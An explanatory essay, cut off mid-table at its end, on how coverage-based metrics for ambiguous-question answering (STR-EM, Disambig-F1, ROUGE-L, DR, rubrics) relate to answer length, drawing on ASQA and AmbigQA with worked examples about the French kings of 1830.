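# Factual coverage and conciseness in generated answers: why disambiguation metrics can reward verbosity

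## Ambiguous questions and what a good long answer must do

An ambiguous question has different correct answers depending on how it is read. A language model that writes in paragraphs can cover all the readings in one answer, and researchers often grade such an answer by counting how many required facts it contains. Writing more seldom lowers that count, so a long answer can outscore a concise one that readers like as much or more. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) reported this effect in *ASQA*, which also introduced a benchmark of the same name, a set of ambiguous questions with paragraph-long reference answers.

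One of their questions is "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" Charles X was king when the year began, but he abdicated on 2 August after the July Revolution, and Louis Philippe I became king on 9 August. The question therefore has two correct answers, and a person who asks it may not know that France had two kings that year.

### From lists of readings to paragraphs

Most earlier tests of factual question answering assumed one correct answer per question. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) examined that assumption in *AmbigQA*, using 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found several, they rewrote the question once per answer, changing as little as possible, so that each rewrite had a single correct answer. A rewrite together with its short answer is a disambiguation. In the most carefully checked portions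 of the data, more than half of the questions needed at least two disambiguations.

The ambiguity is often invisible until someone looks up the facts. The first *Harry Potter* film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and was released in British and American cinemas on 16 November, so a question about when it came out has more than one correct answer. A question about Clay Matthews's record in American football could refer to Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III. In a sample of 100 questions, Min and colleagues found that unclear references to an event were the most common source of ambiguity, at 39%.

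The lists are imperfect. Two workers who listed answers to the same question agreed only in part (60.8, where 100 is full agreement). For the test questions, another worker then reviewed their lists. Some lists also include the same answer twice. The list for "Who was the mother of dragons married to?", about a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, has four disambiguations but only two husbands, each described in two ways. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard that would reduce this list to two entries: a rewrite must have exactly one answer, that answer must also fit the original question, and rewrites with the same answer count as one.

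Any score that counts disambiguations inherits such faults. Even the French example is debatable. The throne was vacant between 2 and 9 August, while Louis Philippe was lieutenant-general of the realm, and whoever draws up the list decides whether a complete answer has to mention that week.

Stelmakh and colleagues started from AmbigQA but thought a bare list of answers would leave many users puzzled. People often ask an ambiguous question because they lack the background that would explain why it has several answers. The AmbigQA entry for France, for example, lists the two kings but omits the revolution that connects them. The team therefore had annotators write a paragraph for each question. They began with 7,207 questions that at least one AmbigQA worker had judged ambiguous. They dropped 417 with more than six disambiguations, which would have been hard to cover in a coherent paragraph,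 and another 474 where their own annotators doubted the disambiguations, leaving 6,316. The 27 annotators studied the instructions alone, reviewed them with the researchers by video, and took a five-question exam. They then spent about 15 minutes on each question, using the disambiguations and relevant Wikipedia pages. Their answers average about 65 words.

The paragraph had to meet four criteria. It had to be complete, with every short answer included in a suitable context, and comprehensive, with enough detail for the user to understand where the ambiguity came from and how the short answers relate to each other. It also had to be fluent, meaning coherent prose, and attributable, meaning that its content was supported by a source, in this case Wikipedia.

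The four requirements do not include conciseness. The software warned annotators when their paragraph was missing a short answer, but Stelmakh and colleagues describe no similar warning for unnecessary text. The annotators kept their answers fairly short anyway. A sample answer in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov, 2023) is also short. It answers "Where is the home stadium of the Michigan Wolverines?" in 36 words, distinguishing the football stadium from the basketball arena.

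The move from lists to paragraphs also made grading harder. Min and colleagues could divide the correct entries in a list by all the entries a system gave, so a system that guessed freely lost points, but a paragraph has no separate entries to count.

A system could avoid the problem by asking the user which reading they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) takes this approach and supplies 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for each. Min and colleagues had decided against it because it prolongs the user's search. Models rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, none of them recent. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the task was simply to answer, they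 nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

### Coverage, factual precision and conciseness

A long answer can succeed or fail in three separate ways. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of required facts that the answer contains. Factual precision is the share of its claims that are true or supported. Conciseness means using no more words than the reader needs.

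The reply "Charles X" to the France question has full factual precision but half the coverage. It is brief but not concise in this sense, because it does not serve a reader who needs both names. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction, based on an experiment in which language models gave instructions to a builder. Message length had little to do with whether the builder got the step right, and short messages were more likely to fail because they left out something the builder needed.

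*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) measures verbosity as the length beyond a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. The paper's factual prompts each have one correct answer, such as the capital of a country, so the minimum is easy to agree on. An ambiguous question has no obvious minimum, because the answer also has to explain why there are several answers.

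Here is a concise answer to the France question, composed as an illustration:

> France had two kings in 1830. Charles X reigned until 2 August, when he abdicated after the July Revolution. Louis Philippe I took the throne on 9 August.

And here is an accurate but bloated one:

> The question of who ruled France in 1830 has more than one answer, because France had two kings that year. The first was Charles X, who came to the throne in September 1824 and held his coronation at Reims the following May. Charles X reigned until 2 August 1830, when he abdicated after the July Revolution. In the same July, Barthélemy Thimonnier obtained a patent for a sewing machine that made 200 stitches a minute. Louis Philippe I took the throne on 9 August and reigned until February 1848. To sum up, Charles X ruled France until 2 August 1830 and Louis Philippe I ruled it from 9 August.

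Both answers name both kings and make only true claims, so both have perfect coverage and factual precision. One is 28 words long and the other is 109, so they can be distinguished only by a measure of conciseness.

The classic statement that an answer can contain too little or too much comes from the philosophy of language, in Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). *Logic and Conversation* treats conversation as cooperative and sets out maxims that speakers normally expect one another to follow. The maxims of quantity require a speaker to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange demands, and no more. In Grice's example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

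Grice was less sure about the rule against saying too much. He allowed that surplus information might merely waste time, and that the maxim of relevance might already exclude it. But he also saw that it could do harm by raising side issues or by leading hearers to think it must have some point. For example, the longer France answer mentions a sewing machine, and a reader could reasonably wonder how that relates to the fall of Charles X.

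### Four kinds of extra text

An overlong answer may contain repetition, true but irrelevant statements, relevant but unneeded detail, or false statements. It helps to separate these because they affect different scores.

The closing sentence of the longer France answer is repetition, and an answer of six sentences hardly needs a summary. Some restatement is legitimate. The grading guide in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) allows limited emphasis or one closing restatement that ties the reasoning to the answer, but it lowers a response's grade for repeating the same conclusion in section after section without new information.

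The sewing machine is true but irrelevant. It belongs to France in 1830 and has no bearing on who ruled.

The coronation at Reims and the end of Louis Philippe's reign are relevant but unnecessary, and this category is the hardest to judge. In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) labelled the sentences of long answers by function. They use "auxiliary information" to mean related material that the question didn't ask for and that could be cut without affecting the answer. About half of the sentences did something other than answer the question. The annotators, all linguistics students, often disagreed about whether a sentence was part of the answer or auxiliary.

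Some of that disagreement is about readers. Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023), in *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, point out that people who know a subject can do without the background. Their annotators picked an average of 1.6 sentences out of 6.2 as the core of an answer. On their own, those sentences often made a poor answer until an edit restored the lost context, so a sentence that does not itself answer the question may still be necessary. Both studies drew mainly on requests for explanation, many from a Reddit forum. Context matters more when a question is ambiguous, because the reader also needs the ambiguity explained. In the France example, the answer should mention the July Revolution but can leave out the coronation.

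For example, it would be false to say that Louis XVIII ruled until March 1830, because Charles X had been king since 1824. A model that invents an extra reading of the question adds this kind of false statement.

Grice put these four faults in different categories: falsehood under quality, irrelevance under relation, excess information under quantity and wordiness under manner. He thought that people would generally judge undue wordiness less harshly than a statement the speaker believed to be false. Automated scores differ in which faults they penalise. A check of factual precision penalises the invented reign of Louis XVIII but not the mention of the sewing machine. A comparison with a reference answer can penalise any words missing from the reference, including true and useful ones. A count of required facts does not directly penalise any of the four faults.

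*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured how common some of these faults were in answers to ASQA questions. Workers marked and labelled each faulty stretch of text. Of these stretches, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or (very rarely) incoherent, and 24% were factual errors. The split somewhat understates factual error, because the workers did not check stretches in the first group for accuracy. Three quarters of the answers also lacked information that the source passages contained. The answers came from T5-large, a small, old model, so the percentages are no guide to current systems.

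Their instructions also show how hard it is to define unneeded detail. Workers had to count background as crucial if the human reference answer had used it. The rule is usable, but it depends on what one annotator happened to write rather than on what a reader needs.

### Kinds of scorer

Research on long answers relies on a few scoring methods. The simplest is exact matching, in which a program searches the long answer for the exact wording of each required short answer. In a second method, a reading-comprehension model tries to answer each disambiguated question using only the long answer. Overlap scores measure how much wording an answer shares with a human-written reference answer. Stelmakh and colleagues used all three methods for ASQA, where they are called STR-EM, Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L, respectively.

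A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, using either general instructions or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. Its judgments depend heavily on how these are worded. For ambiguous questions, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge to penalize an answer heavily for omitting something the user wanted. The instructions also require the answer to introduce nothing irrelevant, but they specify no penalty for doing so. An answer with a stray sentence could still meet the description for the top mark of 10, which is that it "fully and correctly addresses the asking intent".

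Human raters in the ASQA study checked which of the disambiguated questions each answer resolved, then compared answers in pairs for comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. Conciseness was again not a separate criterion, so raters could penalize padding mainly through their overall impression.

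## Why scores that count included facts rise with length

Unlike a human rater, a formula can penalize padding only if part of the formula decreases as the answer gets longer. Of the three ASQA scores, only ROUGE-L has such a part. STR-EM and Disambig-F1 count the required facts in an answer, and adding text seldom removes a fact.

### STR-EM

STR-EM is short for "string exact match". For a single question,

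STR-EM = (disambiguations whose short answer appears in the long answer) ÷ (all listed disambiguations)

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. The France question has two short answers, "Charles X" and "Louis Philippe I". The reply "Charles X" scores 0.5, while the 28-word answer and the 109-word answer both score 1.

Adding a sentence at the start or end of an answer, or between two of its sentences, cannot lower the score. The denominator stays the same because it comes from the benchmark's list, and the numerator cannot shrink because every short answer already in the text is still there. The score rises if the new sentence supplies a missing short answer and otherwise stays the same. Only an insertion that splits a short answer in half could lower the score, and ordinary padding does not do that.

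Mathematicians call this property monotone non-decreasing. In *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, Lin and Bilmes (2011) define it for a function F on sets of sentences as F(A) ≤ F(B) whenever B contains everything in A. One of their examples adds up the credit for each concept that a summary covers. This function becomes STR-EM if the concepts are the short answers and all have equal credit. Lin and Bilmes regard the property as an advantage. If a coverage function also has diminishing returns, a program can build a summary by repeatedly adding the sentence that increases the function's value most. For a fixed number of sentences, the result will have at least 63% of the best possible value.

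Summarization tasks usually limit length, however. Lin and Bilmes maximize coverage within a word budget, so a sentence that adds little takes up room that a better one could have used. STR-EM has no such limit. Without one, no summary can cover more than the full document, and adding text to an answer never lowers its coverage. Lin and Bilmes also describe the reverse problem, which is to find the shortest set of sentences that reaches a given level of coverage. That is close to what conciseness means for an ambiguous question, but STR-EM measures only coverage.

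STR-EM also ignores what the answer says about the names it contains. "Neither Charles X nor Louis Philippe I ever ruled France" would score 1. When it is unclear which readings are on the list, a model can include every candidate without lowering its score. Once an answer contains all the short answers, further text has no effect, so a concise answer scores the same as a longer one that also contains them all.

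This kind of exact-match recall is still in use. *FineRef* (2026), which presents a method for generating long answers with citations, uses it to measure correctness on ASQA and also reports ROUGE-L.

### Disambig-F1

Stelmakh and colleagues considered Disambig-F1 the more principled measure because it tests whether a reader could work out each short answer from the long one. Instead of a human reader, the metric uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in a version trained to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

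For the France question, the program gives RoBERTa the long answer together with one disambiguated question, such as "Who ruled France in 1830 before the July Revolution?" RoBERTa replies with a short stretch of text from the long answer. The program compares that reply with the listed short answer and gives it a mark between 0 and 1. It does the same for each remaining disambiguation, averages the marks for the question, and then averages over all questions:

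Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ φ(ŷᵢₖ, yᵢₖ)

Here N is the number of questions, nₖ is the number of disambiguations of question k, yᵢₖ is a listed short answer, ŷᵢₖ is the answer RoBERTa predicts, and φ is the mark.

The mark is a word-level F1 score. *SQuAD* (2016) defines it by treating the reply and the listed answer as bags of words, ignoring order, punctuation and articles. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the listed answer, recall is the share of the listed answer's words that occur in the reply, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If RoBERTa replies "Louis Philippe" and the listed answer is "Louis Philippe I", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and the mark is 0.8.

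The "F1" in the name can mislead because an F1 score normally penalizes surplus material, whereas here precision applies only to the few words that RoBERTa extracts from the long answer. The rest of the answer does not enter φ, and nₖ again comes from the benchmark's list. Extra text therefore cannot lower the score as long as RoBERTa extracts the same words.

Disambig-F1 is only nearly non-decreasing, though, because RoBERTa may change its replies when text is added. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that added text could easily mislead the reading models of the time. In one example, a model read a paragraph about John Elway and correctly named him as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It switched to Jeff Dean when Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV",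 which resembled the question but did not contradict the right answer.

To make such sentences in bulk, Jia and Liang changed key words in a question, invented an answer of the right type, combined the altered question and the invented answer into a statement, and paid workers to correct the grammar. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score fell from 75% to 36% when they used whichever version of the sentence lowered the score most. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points with a version chosen at random.

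*Power in Numbers* (2024) later found the same weakness. A reading model trained without such distractor sentences scored 29.3% when each paragraph had one added, and 67 of the 100 wrong answers the author checked came from the added sentence.

Ordinary padding is less likely to cause wrong replies than these experiments suggest, because their added sentences were deliberately written to resemble the question. The mention of the sewing machine in the longer France answer does not resemble a question about kings, so it probably would not change RoBERTa's replies. An invented claim that Louis XVIII ruled until March 1830 would be much more likely to cause a wrong reply. The unintended penalty in Disambig-F1 therefore applies mainly to text that could be mistaken for the right answer, and rarely to irrelevant or repetitive text.

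RoBERTa can also pick the wrong name or date from correct text, because a complete answer to an ambiguous question has to contain several of the same kind. Stelmakh and colleagues give this as one likely reason Disambig-F1 was lower than human judges' counts of the questions an answer resolved. They also see a benefit, because an answer that lists every short answer without context cannot easily score high when RoBERTa has no way to tell the short answers apart.

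The ASQA paper acknowledges that STR-EM and Disambig-F1 "only measure the recall of the required information". According to the paper, if an answer contains an invented disambiguation, ROUGE-L should penalize the extra text, and the distraction should lower RoBERTa's accuracy. Since distraction is unreliable, ROUGE-L is the main restraint on length.

### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced a family of scores that compare a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Let L be the length of that sequence, m the length of the human reference and n the length of the answer. Recall is L/m and precision is L/n. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

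ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

For example, if the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the answer is "police kill the gunman", three words match in order and the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The ASQA version also combines matches across sentences, reduces words to their stems, and keeps the better score when there are two references. The simple form is enough to show how length affects the score.

In the F1 form, the answer's length is in the denominator, so every unmatched word lowers the score. Lin's formula has a setting for how much recall counts relative to precision, and the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarization contests, set it so high that only recall counted. The score was then L/m, which, like STR-EM, can never fall when text is added. This was acceptable in the contests because they required summaries of a set length, such as 100 words.

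In the F1 form, added text can still raise the score if enough of it matches. Suppose a writer adds Δn words, of which ΔL extend the matching sequence. The score rises if

ΔL/Δn > L/(m + n)

and the right-hand side is half the current ROUGE-L. At a score of 0.48, about one added word in four has to match. Common words such as "the" and "in" count as matches when they fall in the right order, so some padding pays for part of its own cost.

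Very long answers still have a limited maximum score. The matching sequence cannot be longer than the reference, so a 300-word answer with a 65-word reference can score at most 130/365, or 0.36, even if it contains the whole reference word for word. Very short answers are limited too, since a ten-word answer would score only 20/75, or 0.27, even if every word matched. In effect, the person who wrote the reference sets the best length, and the maximum score falls as an answer gets longer or shorter than that.

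### The DR score

Stelmakh and colleagues combined the two kinds of measure in a geometric mean:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

They chose the geometric mean to penalize systems that raise one score by sacrificing much of the other. It also fixes the rate of exchange between coverage and length. Suppose extra text raises Disambig-F1 by a proportion g and lowers ROUGE-L by a proportion d. DR is then multiplied by √((1 + g)(1 − d)), so it rises only if

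g > d/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is always larger than d, so the proportional gain in Disambig-F1 must exceed the proportional loss in ROUGE-L. The gap widens quickly as the loss grows. A 10% loss requires a gain of just over 11%, while a 50% loss requires a gain of 100%.

This example uses a question with four disambiguations and a 65-word reference. These are ordinary figures for ASQA, where Sun and colleagues count an average of 3.4 different short answers per question. The example assumes that RoBERTa recovers every short answer present, so Disambig-F1 equals coverage. One answer has 60 words, covers three of the four disambiguations and matches 30 words of the reference. Another has 300 words, covers all four and matches 35. The last column of the table shows the best case for a 300-word answer, in which it contains the entire reference.

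| | 60 words | 300 words | 300 words, including the whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguations covered | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Matched words (L) | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| DR | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0.597 |

The 300-word answer scores higher than the 60-word one on STR-EM and Disambig-F1 but lower on DR. Its coverage is a third higher, but its ROUGE-L is 60% lower, and coverage would have to be 150% higher to offset that. Even the 300-word answer that contains the whole reference scores slightly lower on DR than an answer that omits a quarter of the required facts.

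A longer answer can still get a higher DR. If the fuller answer still matched 35 words, it could run to 129 words, more than twice the length of the short one, and still score higher. How much extra length a new disambiguation can offset also depends on how many the answer already covers, because going from one to two doubles coverage while going from three to four raises it by only a third. If the 60-word answer had covered just one disambiguation and still matched 30 words, its DR would have been 0.35, below the 300-word answer's 0.44.

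*Model Analysis & Evaluation for Ambiguous Question Answering* (Papakostas and Papadopoulou, 2023) includes a system that simply returns Wikipedia passages as its answer to each ASQA question. When it returned three passages instead of one, Disambig-F1 rose from 17.5 to 22.8, a gain of 30.3%, and ROUGE-L fell from 31.4 to 22.1, a loss of 29.6%. Although the percentage gain was slightly larger than the loss, DR fell from 23.5 to 22.5, because offsetting a 29.6% loss requires a 42% gain.

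### Rubrics

A rubric extends the same kind of counting to questions that have no list of short answers. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual calculation. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and

rubric score = (weight of criteria met) ÷ (total positive weight)

If every criterion has the same positive weight and checks for one fact, the formula is STR-EM with a model judge in place of the text search. Adding text cannot remove a fact, so the score cannot fall unless the judge reverses its decision on a criterion that the answer already met. *ExecRubrics* also notes that the formula assumes criteria contribute independently and linearly, so a required fact earns the same points wherever it appears in the answer.

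*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) checks whether its scores depend on length, on the grounds that a longer response has more opportunities to meet criteria.

Rubrics can also penalize bad content. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, the numerator includes negative points but the denominator includes only positive ones, so a single conversation can score below zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a variant in which an answer earns credit for avoiding each fault and the denominator is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

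Suppose a rubric for the France question gives 4 points for naming Charles X, 4 for naming Louis Philippe I, 2 for mentioning the July Revolution, and −2 for including irrelevant material. Under the HealthBench formula, the concise answer scores 10/10 and the longer one, which mentions the sewing machine, scores 8/10. The rubric ranks them correctly, but the judge's decision is yes or no, so a writer could add ten more digressions after the first without losing more points. An answer that gained the 2 points for the July Revolution by adding a paragraph of mostly irrelevant history would lose the same 2 points to the penalty.

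Added text can lower a score by at most the total weight of the criteria it can break. These criteria don't need to have negative points. "Every date is correct" and "uses fewer than 100 words" could both carry positive weight, and a longer answer could fail either one. Added text can break a criterion only if the criterion requires something to be absent, such as wrong dates or extra words.

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave most of their weight to whether an answer included required elements. They suggest this is because a rubric writer can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting that a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might become misleading, bloated or off the point. The more weight a rubric gives to included elements, the more closely it behaves like STR-EM.

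### When another sentence stops being worth its price

A writer has no reason to stop if the score never falls, but the gains from continuing get smaller. Lin and Bilmes define diminishing returns to mean that a sentence adds no more to a set of sentences than it would add to any subset of that set. Coverage has this property because a new sentence may repeat facts that earlier ones already supplied.

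A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose each sentence has the same chance q of containing any given required fact, whatever the other sentences contain. The chance that a fact is still missing after n sentences is (1 − q)ⁿ, so on average

coverage = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and one more sentence adds q(1 − q)ⁿ. Now put a fixed price p on each sentence, meaning the amount of coverage a reader would give up to be spared reading it. Another sentence is worth writing only while q(1 − q)ⁿ > p. If p is smaller than q, that is the same as

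n < ln(p/q) / ln(1 − q)

and if p is larger than q, even the first sentence is not worth its price.

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.06, the limit is 4.5, so a writer with four sentences should add a fifth and then stop.

| Sentences | Coverage | Gain from the last sentence | Coverage minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.147 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.072 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.050 | 0.52 |
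| 10 | 0.97 | 0.028×0.43 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The tenth sentence adds about 0.012 to coverage, shown in the table as the product of 0.028, the share of facts still missing after it, and 0.43, which is q/(1 − q). The fifteen-sentence answer scores best on coverage alone, but worse than a single sentence once the length penalty p is included. The best length is not very sensitive to p, since halving p to 0.03 raises it only from five sentences to seven.

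Length alone is also a poor guide to quality in this model. A weaker writer with q = 0.1 should also stop at five sentences if the penalty per sentence is 0.06, but would have covered only 41% of the facts, compared with the stronger writer's 83%.

The model is only an illustration. In real answers, a writer who knows the subject puts the required facts first, so the chance that each sentence adds a new fact starts high and then drops sharply. The concise France answer covers everything in three sentences, so with any penalty for length, a fourth would make it worse. The model is also simplified in that all facts are equally valuable and all sentences are equally tiring to read.

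### When a longer answer deserves its higher score

Extra text raises these scores only when it adds listed facts. The argument so far compares an answer with the same answer plus more text, so it does not imply that every long answer will outscore every short one. As a baseline, Stelmakh and colleagues tested a system that repeated the question eight times. Its output was slightly longer than a typical human answer but contained almost none of the required short answers.

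The argument also does not show that the higher score is a mistake. In the worked example, the 300-word answer covers a reading that the 60-word answer leaves out. A user who had that reading in mind gets nothing useful from the short answer, so STR-EM ranks the two answers correctly for that user and DR ranks them wrongly. Whether the fourth reading justifies another 240 words depends on how many users need it and how much the extra length inconveniences everyone else, and none of the formulas includes either quantity.

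A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias toward long answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then graded all the answers against rubrics that usually included the official answer. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of +0.6 to +0.7. But longer answers to a question also met more of its criteria, and the configurations that wrote longer answers did not score higher overall. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded content rather than length itself. The comparison between configurations is limited because there were only six, from two model families, but the result shows how the number of criteria met can rise with length even when the grader applies every criterion correctly.

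## What the ASQA benchmark showed about long and short answers

A long answer can score higher on coverage without serving its reader any better. Stelmakh and colleagues reported such a case when they introduced ASQA. They scored ten sets of answers to the benchmark's development questions, eight from programs and two from people, and then manually compared six of the sets.

### A passage against its own summary

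Two of the programs start from the same Wikipedia passage, the top result from joint passage retrieval (JPR), a search method for questions with several answers. One returns the passage unedited. The other uses T5-large, which Stelmakh and colleagues had trained on ASQA, to write a short answer from it. The table shows both, along with the other four sets in the human study.

| Answers | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR | Overall human score |
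|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with no passage | 62.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 21.1 |
| T5 summary of one passage | 63.0 | 33.6 | 21.2 | 40.3 | 29.2 | 41.1 |
| T5 summary of five passages | 71.6 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| Top passage, unedited | 196.8 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 37.8 |
| People who searched for themselves | 73.5 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| People who had the disambiguations | 64.8 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 88.9 |

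The passage scored 11.4 points higher than its one-passage summary on STR-EM and 4.6 points higher on Disambig-F1. It scored 9.8 points lower on ROUGE-L and slightly lower on DR, which combines Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L. Its Disambig-F1 was 22% higher than the summary's, but it would have needed to be 32% higher to offset a ROUGE-L score that was 24% lower.

In the human study, the researchers themselves rated the answers without knowing where each one came from. For each of 45 questions, they compared six answers in three pairs. A system earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its score is the percentage of available points it earned.

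Raters found that the passage answered 36.1% of the disambiguated questions, compared with 25.7% for the summary. The passage also scored higher for comprehensiveness (44.4 to 36.7) and fluency (42.2 to 38.9), but the summary scored higher overall (41.1 to 37.8).

Stelmakh and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that the disambiguation metrics ignore conciseness, and that the passage scored higher on them but was a much longer answer. They conclude that a good answer to an ASQA question must be concise as well as correct.

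### What 45 questions can show

The summary's overall score of 41.1% corresponds to 18.5 points from 45 comparisons, and the passage's 37.8% to 17, so the summary led by only one win and one tie. The standard error is about 7 percentage points for each score and about 10 for the difference between them, so a gap of 3.3 could easily be due to chance. If the pairing was random, the passage and its summary were compared directly on only about nine of the 45 questions, and the rest of each score depends on how strong the other opponents were.

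In the study, the passage resolved ten percentage points more of the disambiguated questions than the shorter answer, but raters did not clearly prefer it overall. This does not show that they preferred the shorter answer.

The passage led on every criterion that the raters scored separately but did not lead overall. This supports the paper's explanation, since something outside those criteria may have held the passage back. Length is the obvious candidate, but not the only one. The passage is an encyclopedia excerpt that was not written to answer a particular question, so the reader has to find the answers in it. A 65-word excerpt of the same kind might have done no better.

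The T5 summary of five passages counts against the explanation that raters valued brevity for its own sake. It was just over a third as long as the passage and had similar coverage on both automated metrics, yet it received 16.5 points to the passage's 17. Raters also judged it less accurate, finding that it resolved 28.0% of the disambiguated questions.

The short machine answers in this study were weak, so they are a poor test of what readers think of concise answers. Asked who won the mayor's race in St. Petersburg, Florida, the five-passage system said Rick Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election. It then said Rick Baker won in 2017, and in the next sentence said Kriseman beat Baker that year. The list of correct answers for this question has Kriseman winning in 2013 and 2017 and Bill Foster in 2009, so the system's answer would earn two thirds of the STR-EM credit despite its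 errors.

The human-written answers make a better comparison. People who searched for themselves scored 51.8 on STR-EM, only 6.8 points above the unedited passage, but they scored 74.4 on overall preference, nearly twice the passage's 37.8. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The passage closes 63% of the gap between its T5 summary and these human answers on STR-EM, but none of the gap in overall preference. Some of the raters' preference still reflects coverage that STR-EM missed, because they judged that the human answers resolved 52.7% of the disambiguated questions. The rest could come from length, directness or better writing, which the study cannot separate.

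High coverage did not require long answers. People who could see the disambiguations wrote responses of about 65 words that included 98.4% of the short answers.

A program that pastes together enough retrieved text can score higher on Disambig-F1 than people who research and write an answer. Five unedited JPR passages scored 44.8, while people who did their own searches scored 39.0. Stelmakh and colleagues read this as a sign that better summarization alone might bring systems up to that human level, since the passages already contain the facts.

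The raters did not judge the five-passage output, but its DR would almost certainly be lower than the human answers' 42.3. If each passage is about as long as the first, the output runs to nearly 1,000 words, which limits its ROUGE-L against a 65-word reference to about 12 and its DR to about 24.

### Why a high correlation did not prevent a misranking

Stelmakh and colleagues also measured how closely each automated score tracked overall human judgment across the six sets of answers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, ROUGE-L scored 81.9, Disambig-F1 92.9 and DR 95.2. The difference between DR and Disambig-F1 was not statistically significant. Disambig-F1 correlated almost perfectly (99.4) with the raters' count of resolved questions.

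Yet the passage scores higher than its summary on Disambig-F1 and narrowly lower with the human raters. The metric can still correlate well with human judgment overall, because a correlation depends heavily on how much the systems differ. The overall human scores range from 21.1, for a model with no sources, to 88.9, for trained writers who were given the disambiguations. Any metric that separates those extremes will correlate well with human judgment, however it ranks the systems in between.

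Without the no-passage model and the two human sets, three systems remain, with overall scores between 36.7 and 41.1. Among them, the correlation with overall human judgment is −99 for Disambig-F1 and −55 for DR. The five-passage summary scored 4.5 points higher than the one-passage summary on DR, but 4.4 points lower with the raters. Three systems within the margin of error are not enough to show that either metric is wrong, but they do show that the high correlations came from the easy distinctions.

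The six sets are also a poor test of the effect of length, because only one is long. The other five average between 62.5 and 73.5 words. A metric could badly overrate long answers and still have a high correlation across the six sets.

Automatic metrics correlate much less with human ratings when researchers compare individual answers instead of system averages. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected human ratings of 343 answers that seven language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, gave to ASQA questions. Raters judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was informative, meaning that it gave enough relevant information without excessive redundancy. The average rank correlation with these ratings was 41.4 for exact matching, 23.0 for Disambig-F1 and 11.4 for ROUGE-L.

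Exact matching did best of the three, although it ignores length and the raters were told to look for redundancy. The number of required facts was more useful than similarity to a reference for telling these answers apart. But the result varied a lot by model. The correlation for exact matching was 57.0 on one model's answers and 10.4 on another's.

### Returning more passages

Papakostas and Papadopoulou varied length more directly in their 2023 follow-up. They ran their passage-only system with one, three or five passages and with two search methods: DPR, a neural network that matches questions and passages by meaning, and BM25, an older formula that matches keywords.

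| Search method | Passages | Words | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 1 | 103.5 | 29.3 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 23.5 |
| DPR | 3 | 310.4 | 44.0 | 22.8 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| DPR | 5 | 517.3 | 50.8 | 25.7 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| BM25 | 1 | 103.7 | 18.6 | 10.6 | 28.6 | 17.4 |
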